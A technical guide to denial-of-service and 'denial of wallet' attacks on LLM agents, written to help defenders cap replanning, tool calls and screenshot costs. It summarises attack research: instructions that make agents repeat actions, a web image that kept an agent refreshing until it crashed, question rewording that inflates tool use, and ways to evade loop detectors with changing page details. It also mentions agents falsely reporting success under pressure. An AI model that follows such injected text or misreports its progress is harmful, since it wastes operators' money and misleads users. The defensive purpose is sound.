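# Denial-of-service against LLM agents: limiting replanning, screenshots and tool calls

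## How an agent run uses tokens, time and money

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer service too slow, too expensive or too unreliable to use. An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task in steps. The model reads a request, picks an action such as opening a web page or running a command, reads the result and picks the next action. Companies use agents to fix software, fill in forms and handle customers' mail. Providers usually charge for the model by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than the average English word, and the number of actions an agent will take is not fixed in advance. Anyone who can make the agent take more actions or read more material can slow it down or increase its owner's bill without breaking into anything.

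### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the return policies of three online shops. The program that calls the model first sends it standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (a browser and a search engine) and the user's request. The model replies with a short plan and a first action, opening the first shop's website. The program carries out the action and collects the result, called the observation, such as the page's text, a screenshot or an error. This completes one step. The program then adds the model's reply and the observation to the context, which is all the text and images the model receives in one call, and calls the model again.

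Plans often fail on real websites. If the second shop's policy page returns an error, for example, the model might replan and look for a copy through the search engine. Replanning is a large part of what makes an agent more useful than a fixed script, but it also makes the length of a run hard to predict. In a bad case, the agent enters a replanning cycle, where it keeps returning to a situation it has already been in, even though each step can look sensible.

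A run is everything the agent does for one task. It ends when the model writes a final answer instead of an action, or when the user, a step limit in the program, or a provider that refuses the next call stops it. If the agent has no limits of its own, a run normally ends when the model determines that the task is finished, and that decision depends partly on text written by strangers.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

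An LLM has no memory from one call to the next. If the model is to take account at step 50 of what happened at step 3, its input has to contain step 3 again, along with everything else. Let the first input hold P tokens, and let each step add d tokens (the model's own answer plus the observation). Step 1 then sends P tokens, step 2 sends P + d, and step i sends P + (i − 1)d. Over N steps the input comes to

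$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(P+(i-1)d\bigr)=NP+\frac{dN(N-1)}{2}.$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with its square. For example, if P = 5,000 and d = 2,000, ten steps use 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 input tokens. Fifty steps use 250,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.7 million, which is about nineteen times as many tokens for five times the steps. By the end of step 6, the repeated history has used as many tokens as the repeated first input (30,000 each). Step 50 alone sends 103,000 tokens.

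An attacker can increase either N or d. In the ten-step run, doubling d brings the total to 230,000 tokens, while doubling N brings it to 480,000, so extra steps usually add more tokens. But one large observation can also add many tokens if it arrives early. A 20,000-token page that the agent reads at step 2 of a 50-step run goes back to the model 48 times and adds 960,000 input tokens, compared with 20,000 if the agent reads it at step 49. The same is true of screenshots, because the model converts images into visual tokens that take up context as text does.

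The formula simplifies real runs. Observations vary in size, and many agents drop or summarise old ones. Every model also has a context window, the most tokens it accepts in one call. Once a run reaches that limit and the program starts to trim the history, each further step uses about a full window of tokens, so total use grows linearly again, but at the highest rate the model allows. The formula also leaves out the price of the model's output and any sub-agents (further agents that the first one starts to do part of the work), each of which builds up its own history.

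### What prompt caching changes

Nearly all of those 2.7 million tokens are repeated text, which a provider doesn't have to process again each time. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processed form of the beginning of a prompt, and a later call that starts with exactly the same text resumes from there. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the documentation for this feature in Claude models, describes an automatic mode in which the cached part moves forward as a conversation grows. This mode fits an agent's loop well, and caching saves both processing time and money.

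In its June 2026 price table, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal input price for tokens written to a five-minute cache, 2 times for tokens written to a one-hour cache, and 0.1 times for tokens read from the cache. A million tokens on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, cost $1.00 as ordinary input, $1.25 as a five-minute cache write, $0.10 as a cache read and $5.00 as output.

In the 50-step example, the program sends 103,000 input tokens for the first time and 2,597,000 as repeats. The input costs $2.70 without caching. With caching at every step, it costs about $0.39, made up of $0.13 for the new tokens and $0.26 for the repeats. Caching reduces the input cost of the ten-step run from $0.14 to $0.04. Discounts may since have become larger. *Anthropic Claude Prompt Caching* (Cable, 2026) puts cache reads on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a twentieth of the input price. In its example,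 sending a 20,000-token prompt a hundred times costs $4.00 without caching and about $0.25 with it. These figures come from a vendor, not Anthropic.

Caching can cut the input bill by a factor of seven or more, but the bill still grows faster than the number of steps. On the Haiku prices, the 50-step run costs nearly ten times as much as the ten-step run, because the squared term remains, though at a tenth of the price. Caching doesn't reduce the price of output, the fees for paid tools or the time tools take to respond, and cached history fills the context window just as uncached history does. Fresh material also costs a quarter more than it would without a cache, so caching is poor value when the agent takes in a stream of large pages and reads each one only once before the run ends.

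The discount is also easy to lose. Cable warns that even reordering a tool definition breaks the cache, without raising an error. An agent that trims old observations to save tokens changes the text that the cache depends on, so it has to pay to write the history again from that point on. If a slow tool delays every step for longer than the cache lasts, each call has to write the whole history again, and the 50-step run costs about $3.38, more than it would without caching. A worst-case estimate for a run should use the uncached price or a higher one, since an attacker may be able to influence whether the cache works.

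### Three harms, and the resources behind them

The victim may get a late answer, a large bill, or an unfinished task. These problems often occur together, but each can occur without the others. A tool that takes ten minutes to reply causes a long delay but adds hardly any tokens. An agent that hands its work to twenty sub-agents at once may finish on time but be very expensive to run. A page full of irrelevant text can push the original instructions out of the context, after which the agent goes off task and stops without finishing, though the bill is small.

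Security writers call an attack "denial of wallet" when its main harm is the bill. The service stays up, but its owner pays for work that nobody wanted. Limits help most against this harm, but they partly replace it with failed tasks. A cap of 30 steps limits the bill by stopping the task at step 30, which may satisfy an attacker who only wanted the task to fail.

Behind the three harms lie six resources.

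| Resource | What uses it up during a run | What happens when it runs short |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Repeated history, long pages, images, long answers | The input no longer fits, or the model loses earlier instructions |
| Money | Model calls, paid tools, rented computers | The owner gets a large bill, or the account's credit ends mid-task |
| Wall-clock time | Steps in sequence, slow tools, waits between retries | The user gives up or the session expires |
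| Memory | Long contexts on the model's hardware, open browser tabs | Other runs on the same machine slow down or crash |
| Disk | Downloads, saved screenshots, logs | Writes fail, for this run and its neighbours |
| Rate limits | Many calls or many tokens in a short time | The provider refuses further calls from the whole account |

The last three rows matter because the damage can spread to people who had no contact with the hostile page. Memory is the best-documented case. The hardware running a model keeps intermediate results for every token of the runs in progress in the key-value (KV) cache. Promptfoo's *Stealthy Tool Chain Amplification*, a vendor's summary of an attack through an agent's tools, reports that the attack raised peak KV cache occupancy from under 1% to between 35% and 74% and slowed other users' ordinary work on the same hardware by 50% to over 60%. A company that runs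 its own model would face these effects directly, while one that rents a model through an API leaves the memory problem to the provider and sees the attack as a bill or a refused call.

### Who can make a run expensive

The most obvious attacker is a malicious user, who can write a request with no natural end or attach an enormous file. If the service charges a flat monthly fee, the operator pays for the tokens. But users generally have accounts, and the operator can set a quota on an account or close it. Stolen credentials weaken that defence because the quota and the bill then belong to someone else.

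An attacker who writes a page or file that the agent reads controls one of the agent's observations, and needs no account with anyone. Some of these attacks use prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as instructions. Others work without instructions, using a very long page or a chain of pages that each refer the reader to the next for the answer. The attacker has to wait for an agent to read the page, but a single page can affect every agent that reads it.

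The operator of a tool is probably in the strongest position to mount such an attack. Agents increasingly reach outside services through shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, and whoever runs such a service writes the description the model uses to decide when to call it. The operator also sees the arguments of each call and chooses what to reply and when. Because an agent may call the tool many times in one run, a hostile operator can adjust during the run, while the author of a static page has to guess beforehand. Prompt Security, another vendor, lists the patterns an attacker might try to induce: a failing call that the agent retries forever, the same work delegated to several agents, and retrieval of new data with no natural endpoint. A tool storm is a burst or long chain of calls far beyond what the task needs.

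An agent under attack may have received only one ordinary request from one paying customer. The extra work happens inside the agent's loop, so a limit on incoming requests per minute counts it all as a single request. In a network denial-of-service attack, by contrast, the attacker sends more traffic than the server can handle, usually from many machines, and the defender can see that traffic and filter it. The attack on an agent more closely resembles older attacks in which a short message makes a server do a large amount of computation, such as the decryption that opens a secure connection.

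MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general fault as asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can make a product use excessive resources without doing equivalent work or proving authorisation. The usual measure of the effect on the victim is the amplification factor, which is the resources used under attack divided by the resources used on the same task without an attack. A run that normally uses 140,000 input tokens but uses 2.7 million under attack has an amplification factor of about 19.

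A factor means little without knowing which resource it refers to and what the normal figure was. For the tool attack above, Promptfoo gives a factor of up to 658 for token cost and between 100 and 560 for energy. It also reports an output of over 60,000 tokens per query under attack. If that output and the factor of 658 belong to the same case, the normal answer was only about 90 tokens long, which partly explains why the factor is so large. The absolute figure is often more useful to whoever pays the bill. The factor also leaves out what the attacker spent, although the asymmetry is dangerous because the attack costs little.

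A runaway loop can also occur without an attacker. A bug may make a shop's login page redirect to itself, or a search tool may time out under load while the agent keeps retrying. The log of such a run can be indistinguishable from the log of an attack. A cap on steps or money works whatever caused the loop, so it is useful even when nobody is attacking. When choosing the limits, however, it matters that an attacker can adapt to them and a bug can't. An attacker who learns that runs end at 50 steps can aim for 49 and repeat this across a thousand runs, so limits tested only by accidental loops may look safer than they are.

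### How OWASP ranks the problem

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers, calls this family of problems unbounded consumption. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* ranked the risk tenth out of ten. The definition covered applications that let users conduct "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one use of the model to produce output), leading to denial of service, economic loss, model theft and degraded service. The examples already included denial of wallet, but described it in terms of volume, with the attacker starting a great many operations on a service that charges per use.

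OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in early August 2026, which now ranks unbounded consumption sixth. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the core of the definition is much the same: an application allows excessive and uncontrolled inferences, which attackers can use to disrupt the service, inflict unsustainable costs or copy the model. Copying a model is different from attacking an agent's loop, although both attacks exploit the lack of a limit on use.

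The OWASP entry's emphasis has changed more than its definition. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes a shift from denial of service to cost asymmetry. In the passage it quotes from the entry, attackers can use crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows to trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", which covers far more than a user sending too many requests. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds technical reasons why a single request can now cost so much: models generate long hidden reasoning before they answer, models accept images and other media, and agents turn one request into many operations.

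The new edition's ranking combined a vote among practitioners, weighted at 75%, with data on 6,639 real incidents, weighted at 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes the four-place rise of unbounded consumption to the voters, who now give more weight to the exhaustion of resources and money. Misinformation also rose, by two places, but because of the incident data. The sixth place of unbounded consumption is therefore good evidence that people who build and defend these systems worry more about runaway cost than they did a year earlier, but much weaker evidence of how often attackers cause it.

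In the new list, resource exhaustion is more an outcome than an entry point. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a French-language account, arranges the risks in three concentric rings, with entry points such as prompt injection on the outside, amplifiers such as excessive agency (an agent with more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job needs) in the middle, and three final harms, including overconsumption, at the centre. The hostile page from the previous section follows that path. Someone who has to limit an agent's loop needs both this list and the separate OWASP Agentic Top 10. Help Net Security reports that the project leads treat the model in this list as a component of an application, and refer readers to the Agentic list once the model has tools, memory and downstream consequences.

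According to both Invicti and Citadelo, a limit on the number of requests is no longer sufficient by itself under the 2026 entry. The entry calls for cost controls that count tokens, hard spending caps, and agent-level circuit breakers that stop further calls when a run recurses too deeply or loops.

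## Limiting how often an agent replans

Replanning helps as long as the new plan leads the agent to a state it hasn't already reached. A program can stop a replanning cycle by counting replans, but it has to count them in a way that distinguishes a stuck agent from one that is working through a hard task.

### How a cycle starts and what keeps it going

Suppose the agent that compares three shops' return policies opens the second shop's policy page at step 4 and gets an error. It revises its plan, opens the shop's home page at step 5, opens the help menu at step 6 and follows a "Returns" link at step 7, which leads to the same page and the same error. The agent may then try the search engine, where the first result is that page again. Each new plan leads back to the error from step 4 and adds more text to the agent's context.

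In the earlier examples, the first input was 5,000 tokens and each later step added 2,000. With those figures, six rounds of this three-step cycle lengthen a ten-step run to 28 steps and raise its total input from 140,000 to 896,000 tokens, an amplification factor of 6.4.

In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent stuck in a cycle in a text simulation of household chores. The agent had to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then examined the microwave, opened it, saw the tomato, closed it and examined it again. Nobody was attacking the agent, and every command worked. Without intervention, it continued until it reached its limit of 100 steps.

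An attacker can produce the same pattern in several ways. If a server accepts a form but returns a failure message, the agent looks for another way to submit it and may place an order twice. A goal that no action can satisfy keeps the agent replanning. Two pages can also send the agent back and forth if each refers to the other for the current policy. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of endless loops in agents' code, assumes an attacker who can't change the code. Ordinary inputs such as documents, URLs, issue reports and support tickets are enough to cause the errors and retries.

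Browser agents tend to go in circles because they don't keep track of the pages they have visited. *See and Remember* (2026) proposes keeping a list of visited URLs outside the model. When the agent reaches a dead end, the program uses the list to return it to the last valid page.

The error messages that stay in the context add to the cost, but they also help keep the agent from repeating calls. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) took 300 histories from runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and stopped each one just before the next action. The model repeated its latest tool call in 3.3% of samples when the call and its result were still in the history, and in 48.8% when they were removed.

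An agent that summarises its history to save tokens can therefore take more steps. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that agents solve through long sequences of tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. This rose to 57.3% when the program summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048. Keeping earlier calls in the context doesn't always prevent loops either, since in a quarter of the summarised runs the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still there.

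### Experiments that made agents loop

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, a 2024 preprint that later appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025) was an early study of loops as an attack. The researchers tested agents in an emulator, where a second language model generates the tools' replies, so they could run 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools without paying for real services. The attack added an instruction to the end of the user's request, telling the agent to repeat its previous action many times.

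| Model running the agent | Failed tasks without attack | Failed tasks with attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| Claude-2 | 10.5% | 88.1% |

These rates apply when the attacker can write into the request itself. The researchers also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for spreadsheet files, and tested the instruction in different places. In the user's request, the instruction succeeded in 90% of cases against the Gmail agent and 85% against the spreadsheet agent. It succeeded in 20% of cases when placed in an email that the Gmail agent read, and never when placed in a spreadsheet file. When the attacker controlled the spreadsheet agent, which passed its results to the Gmail agent, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases. In 2024, an outsider who could only plant text in a file or message therefore had a much weaker attack than someone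 who could write the request or control another agent.

The experiment measured failed tasks, mostly as judged by the agent itself. It didn't count tokens, so it gives no amplification factor, and all three models are now old. Its result on defences is probably the most durable. Zhang and colleagues asked the model to inspect each request before acting on it. The model flagged none of the loop attacks when asked whether the request was harmful or broke the rules, and 20% of the complete requests when asked whether it would deliberately cause a malfunction. An instruction to repeat an action doesn't look dangerous, but a counter in the program can detect the repetition without recognising the attacker's intent.

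In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary web page to get an agent stuck in a loop. They built a site about European cities where visitors could post comments and images, and asked agents to summarise it. Text in one image advised refreshing the page until certain content appeared, which it never did. OpenOperator, an agent that works in a remote browser, refreshed the page for several minutes and then crashed.

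This was a single demonstration, without a count of steps or cost. Shapira and colleagues also ran 20 trials for each combination of attack and model with another agent, Browser Use, and report success rates of 90–100% for denial of service and phishing together. That range is not a success rate for endless loops alone, partly because their denial-of-service attacks include messages that make an agent give up early. The demonstration shows that a third party can keep an agent busy without ordering it to ignore its instructions. The text in the image looked like help with the user's task, so the agent had a plausible reason for every refresh.

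Li and Wang (2026), in *Sponge Tool Attack*, lengthened runs without creating a loop by rewording the user's question so that it kept its meaning but led the agent to use more tools. During preparation, one model rewrites the question, a second criticises the result, and a third turns the successful attempts into general rules. This preparation used only 17 sample questions, and afterwards the attacker needs one rewrite per new question.

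Six models were tested on 1,775 questions under two caps on tool calls. Under a cap of 15, the average run grew by 1.0 to 3.3 calls, depending on the model, and the share of runs that hit the cap rose by 3.8 to 26.5 percentage points. Under a cap of 40, the increases were 0.9 to 3.6 calls and 2.4 to 24.2 points. The operator pays for the extra work, but accuracy changed by no more than 2.6 points in any of the four agent frameworks tried with two of the models.

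One to three extra calls is a small effect compared with an endless loop, and the models tested were small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL-7B. But repeat detection can miss this kind of attack. In the model whose tool use Li and Wang examined closely, the changes came mainly in the middle and late stages of a run, where the agent swapped one tool for another with a similar function, such as one kind of search for another. If each call is different, the agent never returns to an earlier state, and only a limit on the whole run will stop it.

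Newer models also loop when nobody attacks them, so agents still need a limit. Chen and colleagues count a loop whenever an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same observation. Across six Qwen and Gemini models that worked from summarised histories, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of other runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, the figures were 48% and 12%. Hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, so loops may not explain the whole gap. The experiment didn't repeat the attack from *Breaking Agents*, so it doesn't show how often newer models would obey such an instruction.

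### Three caps and the bound they give

A run cap limits the total number of replans in a run. A cap per plan step limits the replans for one part of the task, such as finding the second shop's policy. A cap per state limits the replans that start from the same situation. This cap needs a state fingerprint, a short value that the program computes from the agent's situation so that it can recognise the situation when it recurs.

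The program keeps the counts outside the model's context, where a summary can't erase them and text on a page can't reset them. Each time the agent wants to replan, the program does the following:

1. It computes the state fingerprint and looks up the counts for that state, the current plan step and the run.
2. If the run has reached its cap, the program ends the run.
3. If the state or the plan step has reached its cap, the program marks that part of the task as failed and moves the agent to the next part.
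4. Otherwise, it adds one to all three counts and lets the model replan.

Many agents never write a separate plan and just choose the next action. For these agents, the program can count actions that failed or changed nothing, since a planning agent would revise its plan after either.

Let R be the run cap, r the number of replans allowed in each state, and S the number of distinct states in which the agent replans. Every replan starts from some state, and no state allows more than r of them, so the per-state caps together allow at most rS. The run cap allows at most R. The number of replans in the run is therefore at most

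$$\min(R,\ rS).$$

With S = 12, r = 2 and R = 8, the per-state caps would allow 24 replans, so the run cap of 8 is reached first. If the agent is cycling between three pages, S = 3 and the per-state caps stop it after 6 replans. If it is stuck on one page, they stop it after 2. The run cap limits the worst case, while the per-state cap stops a tight cycle early and leaves the remaining replans for the rest of the task.

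A cap on replans per plan step also limits the total. If the plan has K steps and each allows q replans, the agent can replan at most qK times. But K can grow, because a revised plan may contain new steps, each with a fresh allowance. *LocalLSTC* (2026), a design for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, declares a stall after three steps without change under the same subgoal. But it first counts any proposed move to a different subgoal as an advance, so a model that keeps proposing new subgoals could probably avoid the stall indefinitely. Tying the cap to the parts of the user's original request is safer, because the agent can't rename them.

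A cap on replans also doesn't limit the number of steps unless each plan has its own step limit. With R = 8, the agent can follow nine plans, the first and eight revisions. If the program allows five steps per plan, the run can use at most 45 steps and, based on the earlier figures, about 2.2 million input tokens. Without a limit per plan, a single plan to "keep refreshing until the data loads" could run forever without a replan.

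### What goes into a state fingerprint

A fingerprint is usually a hash, a short string that a program computes from a longer input. The same input always gives the same hash, so the choice of input determines which situations count as the same.

For agents in text environments, Yu and colleagues use the fields that describe the current situation: the agent's location, what it is carrying, the confirmed condition of objects and the actions now available. They leave out the history and the step number because both change at every step, even when the agent is repeating itself. For an agent that calls tools, Chen and colleagues put the call into a standard form, so that differences in formatting don't matter, and combine it with the observation it returned. Removing timestamps and request numbers from error messages also makes sense, since they would otherwise make the same error look new each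 time.

A browser agent needs a description of the page, which could reasonably include the address without its tracking and session codes, the main headings, any open dialog or error message, and the contents of form fields. If the agent works only from screenshots, the program has to decide when two of them are similar enough. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares successive screens in this approximate way. Clicks also need approximate matching, because an agent that presses the same button twice rarely hits the same pixel. *CANDID* (2026), another design for computer-operating agents, groups clicks that land within a set distance of each other.

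Most of these systems count how often the agent takes the same action in the same state. That works for an agent that presses a dead button five times, but it can miss a replanning cycle, where the agent returns to the same page and tries something different each time. In the shop example, using the menu and using the search engine are different actions, so counting repeated state-action pairs would take longer to detect the cycle. A cap on replans should instead count how often the agent returns to a state, regardless of the action it takes there.

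The program also has to look back far enough. The formula Han and colleagues give for detecting recurring screens compares only the last three. An agent that alternates between pages A and B never sees the same screen three times in a row, so it doesn't trigger this rule. Their system also has a model review the recent history, and that model may order a change of strategy. Counting how often each screen appears over the whole run would catch the alternation without another model call.

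### Pages that change and fingerprints that are too coarse

The bound rS is useful only while S stays small. If a page shows a visitor counter or a clock, or has a random code in its address, and the fingerprint includes that detail, each visit produces a new state. S then grows by one with every visit, no state reaches its cap, and rS grows for as long as the run continues. An attacker can easily add such a detail. Shapira and colleagues warn that slight variations can get past a ban on repeated actions. Only the run cap still limits replanning in this case, so a per-state cap can't replace it.

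The program can make the attack harder by leaving easily changed details out of the fingerprint. The fingerprint might include only the website's domain and the agent's current subtask. An attacker would then need a new domain for each new state, but the program would also treat every page on a large site as the same place.

A fingerprint that coarse causes false stops. An agent reading ten pages of search results has good reason to visit nearly identical addresses, and an agent waiting for a software build has to repeat the same status check until the result changes. In the CodeGym results, 29.9% of the repeated calls that Qwen3-8B made before any special training returned new information. A fingerprint built from the call alone would have counted all of these as repeats without progress, while one that includes the observation would not have. But a hostile page controls the observation,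 so including it in the fingerprint also makes it easier for an attacker to avoid triggering a stop.

*CANDID* handles this in two stages. A coarse comparison with recent actions flags a possible loop, and the program then asks the model to check the task, the current screenshot and the recent steps before it treats the run as looping. The second stage can keep a legitimate run from being stopped, but it requires another model call and relies on a model that is reading the hostile page. The program should therefore let the model's verdict lift a per-state cap only a fixed number of times, and never let it lift the run cap.

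The program can offer a separate "wait" action, with its own time limit, for when the agent has a legitimate reason to wait. The agent then doesn't need to refresh a page repeatedly, so the per-state cap can stay strict.

### What current agents count

Published agents use low thresholds, usually two to five repeats, but react very differently when they reach them. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes a web agent that halts, and Chen and colleagues mention the rule in OpenHands, an open-source platform for programming agents.

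| Agent | What it counts | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena agent, in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* | Same action on the same observation; invalid actions in a row | More than 3; 3 | The run halts |
| OpenHands, as described by Chen and colleagues | Same action with the same observation, in a row | 4 | The program marks the agent as stuck |
| *LocalLSTC* | Same action with the same result | 3 for commands and software interfaces, 5 for the graphical interface | The program blocks the next attempt, and the agent replans |
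| Han and colleagues | Same action without visible change; same screen | 2; 3 | The agent must switch its way of working or its strategy |
| Yu and colleagues | Same action in the same state | 2 earlier executions | A stronger model takes over for up to two actions |

*LocalLSTC* sets a higher threshold for graphical interfaces, which probably helps with buttons that respond late. Its response to repeated results needs a run cap as a backup, because the record of each blocked attempt interrupts the sequence of identical results, and the agent may try the same action again after it replans.

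General-purpose frameworks mostly limit the length of a run instead of looking for repeats, and they measure length in different units. LangGraph, which builds an agent as a graph of connected operations, counts steps through the graph, and a model call followed by a tool call is normally two steps. The OpenAI Agents SDK counts turns, each made up of one model call and any tools it triggers. A limit of 20 allows about 10 rounds of the agent's loop in LangGraph and 20 in the OpenAI Agents SDK. LangChain and CrewAI also limit iterations or model calls. None of these limits count replans, so a developer who wants the three caps above has to add the counters.

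Default step limits, and what happens when a run reaches them, differ between frameworks and change between releases. One framework may raise an error and lose the work so far, while another asks the model for a final answer. A developer should set the limit explicitly, then connect a tool that always fails and see how the installed version ends the run. This test is useful even where a limit exists, because *When Agents Do Not Stop* warns that step limits, retry caps and timeouts may be disabled or cover only part of the path that repeats. Limits also multiply when one loop sits inside another. If a tool makes up to five attempts per call, the agent can make 20 calls per run, and the surrounding workflow can run the agent three times, one task can cause 300 attempts.

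### Choosing the numbers

The best evidence for a per-state threshold comes from Yu and colleagues, who tried three values on 60 tasks in text environments. Their agent normally used Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning, and called in a larger model when an action was about to recur. The agent solved 53 tasks whether the larger model stepped in after one earlier execution or two, but it made 1,006 requests to that model with a threshold of one and 833 with a threshold of two. With a threshold of three, it solved only 47 tasks and made 975 requests. Sixty tasks are too few to settle a small difference, but the results give some support for r = 2 as a starting point. A higher value may be better where tools often fail briefly and then recover.

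Detecting repetition early matters because agents rarely recover from it on their own. On MapReader, a set of navigation tasks, Jev running alone solved all 36 tasks in which it didn't repeat itself, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did.

Blocking a repeated action doesn't help the agent find a better one. On the same tasks, a block cut Jev's executions beyond the threshold from 5,462 to about 40, but raised its successes only from 39 to 62 out of 100. When the larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, took over briefly at the same threshold, the agent solved 97.

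Blocking repeated tool calls can also save little. Chen and colleagues tested a block that refuses a repeated call and returns the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed calls it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block. Steps per task fell only from 15.00 to 14.71, while tokens rose slightly, from 23,900 to 24,900. The block avoided running the tool again, but each refused proposal still required a model call, so refused attempts should count toward the caps.

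With a capable model, a loop breaker may mainly reduce wasted steps rather than help the agent finish more tasks. When Han and colleagues removed the loop breaker from their agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, its success rate on 361 desktop tasks went from 71.67% to 71.63%. With Gemini 3 Flash, which is more prone to loops, the loop breaker cut wasted steps nearly in half. These tests involved no attacker, so they measure only its effect in everyday use. The loop breaker did no visible harm to Sonnet's results, which matters because a defence that damages normal work is hard to keep switched on.

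The run cap involves a clearer trade-off. Han and colleagues tested five models on the desktop tasks with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.15% | 63.14% | 68.77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.69% | 66.80% | 72.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.13% | 71.11% | 71.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.58% | 71.00% | 74.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.75% | 73.85% | 77.45% |

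A cap of 15 would stop many legitimate runs. Going from 50 to 100 steps adds between 0.6 and 5.7 points but, based on the earlier figures, raises the maximum input per run from 2.7 million to 10.4 million tokens. The extra steps barely help Sonnet 4.6 but may be worthwhile for the two Gemini models. An operator can make the same comparison on its own tasks and set R based on how many replans its successful runs needed. If nearly all of them needed five or fewer, a cap of 8 leaves some room. The program can still stop a run earlier if it reaches the token or money budgets described in a later section.

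### What the agent should do at the cap

When a run reaches a cap, the program should keep the partial results rather than just raise an error and discard them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, recommends that the agent explain what it accomplished and why it couldn't finish, suggest what would help, and save its state so that the task can be resumed. In the shop example, the user would get two return policies and a note that the third page returned an error on every attempt. The program has to reserve enough tokens for this final answer before the run reaches its cap.

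Returning partial work is the best default when the parts of a task are independent. It is dangerous when the user might mistake an incomplete result for a complete one, such as a total that leaves out one of three invoices. The program, rather than the model, should therefore add the reason for stopping to the result. A model pushed to finish may wrongly report success, and *CANDID* doesn't let the agent mark a task as done while it is recovering from a loop.

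Asking the user makes sense when the user can remove the obstacle, for example by logging in or choosing between two accounts. The question should be based on the program's own record of what failed, because text copied from a hostile page could persuade the user to approve something harmful. An agent that runs overnight also needs to stop waiting for an answer after a set time and return its partial work.

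If the last action may have changed something, the agent should stop and report it. A payment page that returns an error may still have taken the money, and retrying could take it again. Yu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in a cooking game, where 11 of 100 runs still ended in a loss after an irreversible action, such as ruining an ingredient. A limit triggered by repeated actions can't prevent such mistakes, so these actions need a check before the first attempt.

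A resumed run should keep its old counts. If every "continue" gave the agent eight new replans, a malicious user could waste the operator's money by pressing it repeatedly, and a program that automatically restarts failed tasks would waste money without anyone noticing. The user can still grant more replans, but must do so explicitly after seeing the cost so far.

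## Limiting the size and number of screenshots

A cap on replans and steps limits how often the program calls the model, but not how much the model processes in each call. Agents that operate a browser, phone or desktop often take a screenshot after every action, and one screenshot can take up as much context as several pages of text. Someone who controls a web page or file may affect how large the images are, how many the agent collects and how much the model writes about them.

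### Four costs of one image

Image files are usually compressed, so software has to decode them into a full grid of pixels before it can resize or read them. Decoding takes memory on the agent's machine, the model's server, or both. The model then converts the pixels into visual tokens, which add to the bill and take up space in the context. If the program keeps the screenshot in the history, it sends those tokens again at every later step. The content of an image can also make the model write a much longer answer, and output tokens generally cost more than input tokens.

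| Cost | What increases it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for decoding | Width, height and number of frames | Pixel and frame caps that apply before decoding |
| Visual tokens | Width and height after any resizing | Smaller captures and downscaling |
| Repeated history | Number of old screenshots in the context | Dropping old screenshots |
| Long output | Patterns or text in the image | A cap on output tokens |

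Each of the four kinds of resource use needs its own limit. A small image can lead to a long answer, and a large one can exhaust the memory of the agent's own machine before the provider shrinks it for the model. A limit on file size helps with uploads but doesn't reliably control any of the four, because a very large image of a single colour compresses to a tiny file.

### How pixels become tokens

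A vision-language model is an LLM connected to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a form the LLM can read. The encoder divides the image into small square patches. Many models then merge neighbouring patches, and the LLM reads the resulting visual tokens along with the text. If each token covers a square p pixels wide, an image of width W and height H needs about

$$T=\frac{WH}{p^2}$$

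tokens. Doubling both the width and the height therefore quadruples the number of tokens.

The value of p depends on the model. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, report that Qwen2-VL converts an image of 336×336 pixels into 144 tokens, which gives p = 28. For the newer Qwen3-VL, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AQuaUI*, give a figure of about 3,000 tokens for a 2400×1080 phone screenshot, or one token for roughly 864 pixels. At that rate, and without any resizing, images of different sizes would cost the following:

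| Image | Memory at 4 bytes per pixel | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1280×720 browser window | 3.7 MB | 1,070 |
| 2400×1080 phone screen | 10.4 MB | 3,000 |
| 3840×2160 desktop | 33 MB | 9,600 |
| 1920×100,000 capture of a whole web page | 768 MB | 222,000 |
| 20,000×20,000 image file | 1.6 GB | 463,000 |

Some models use the same number of tokens for every image, regardless of its size. According to Luo and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens per image, and the older BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use 32.

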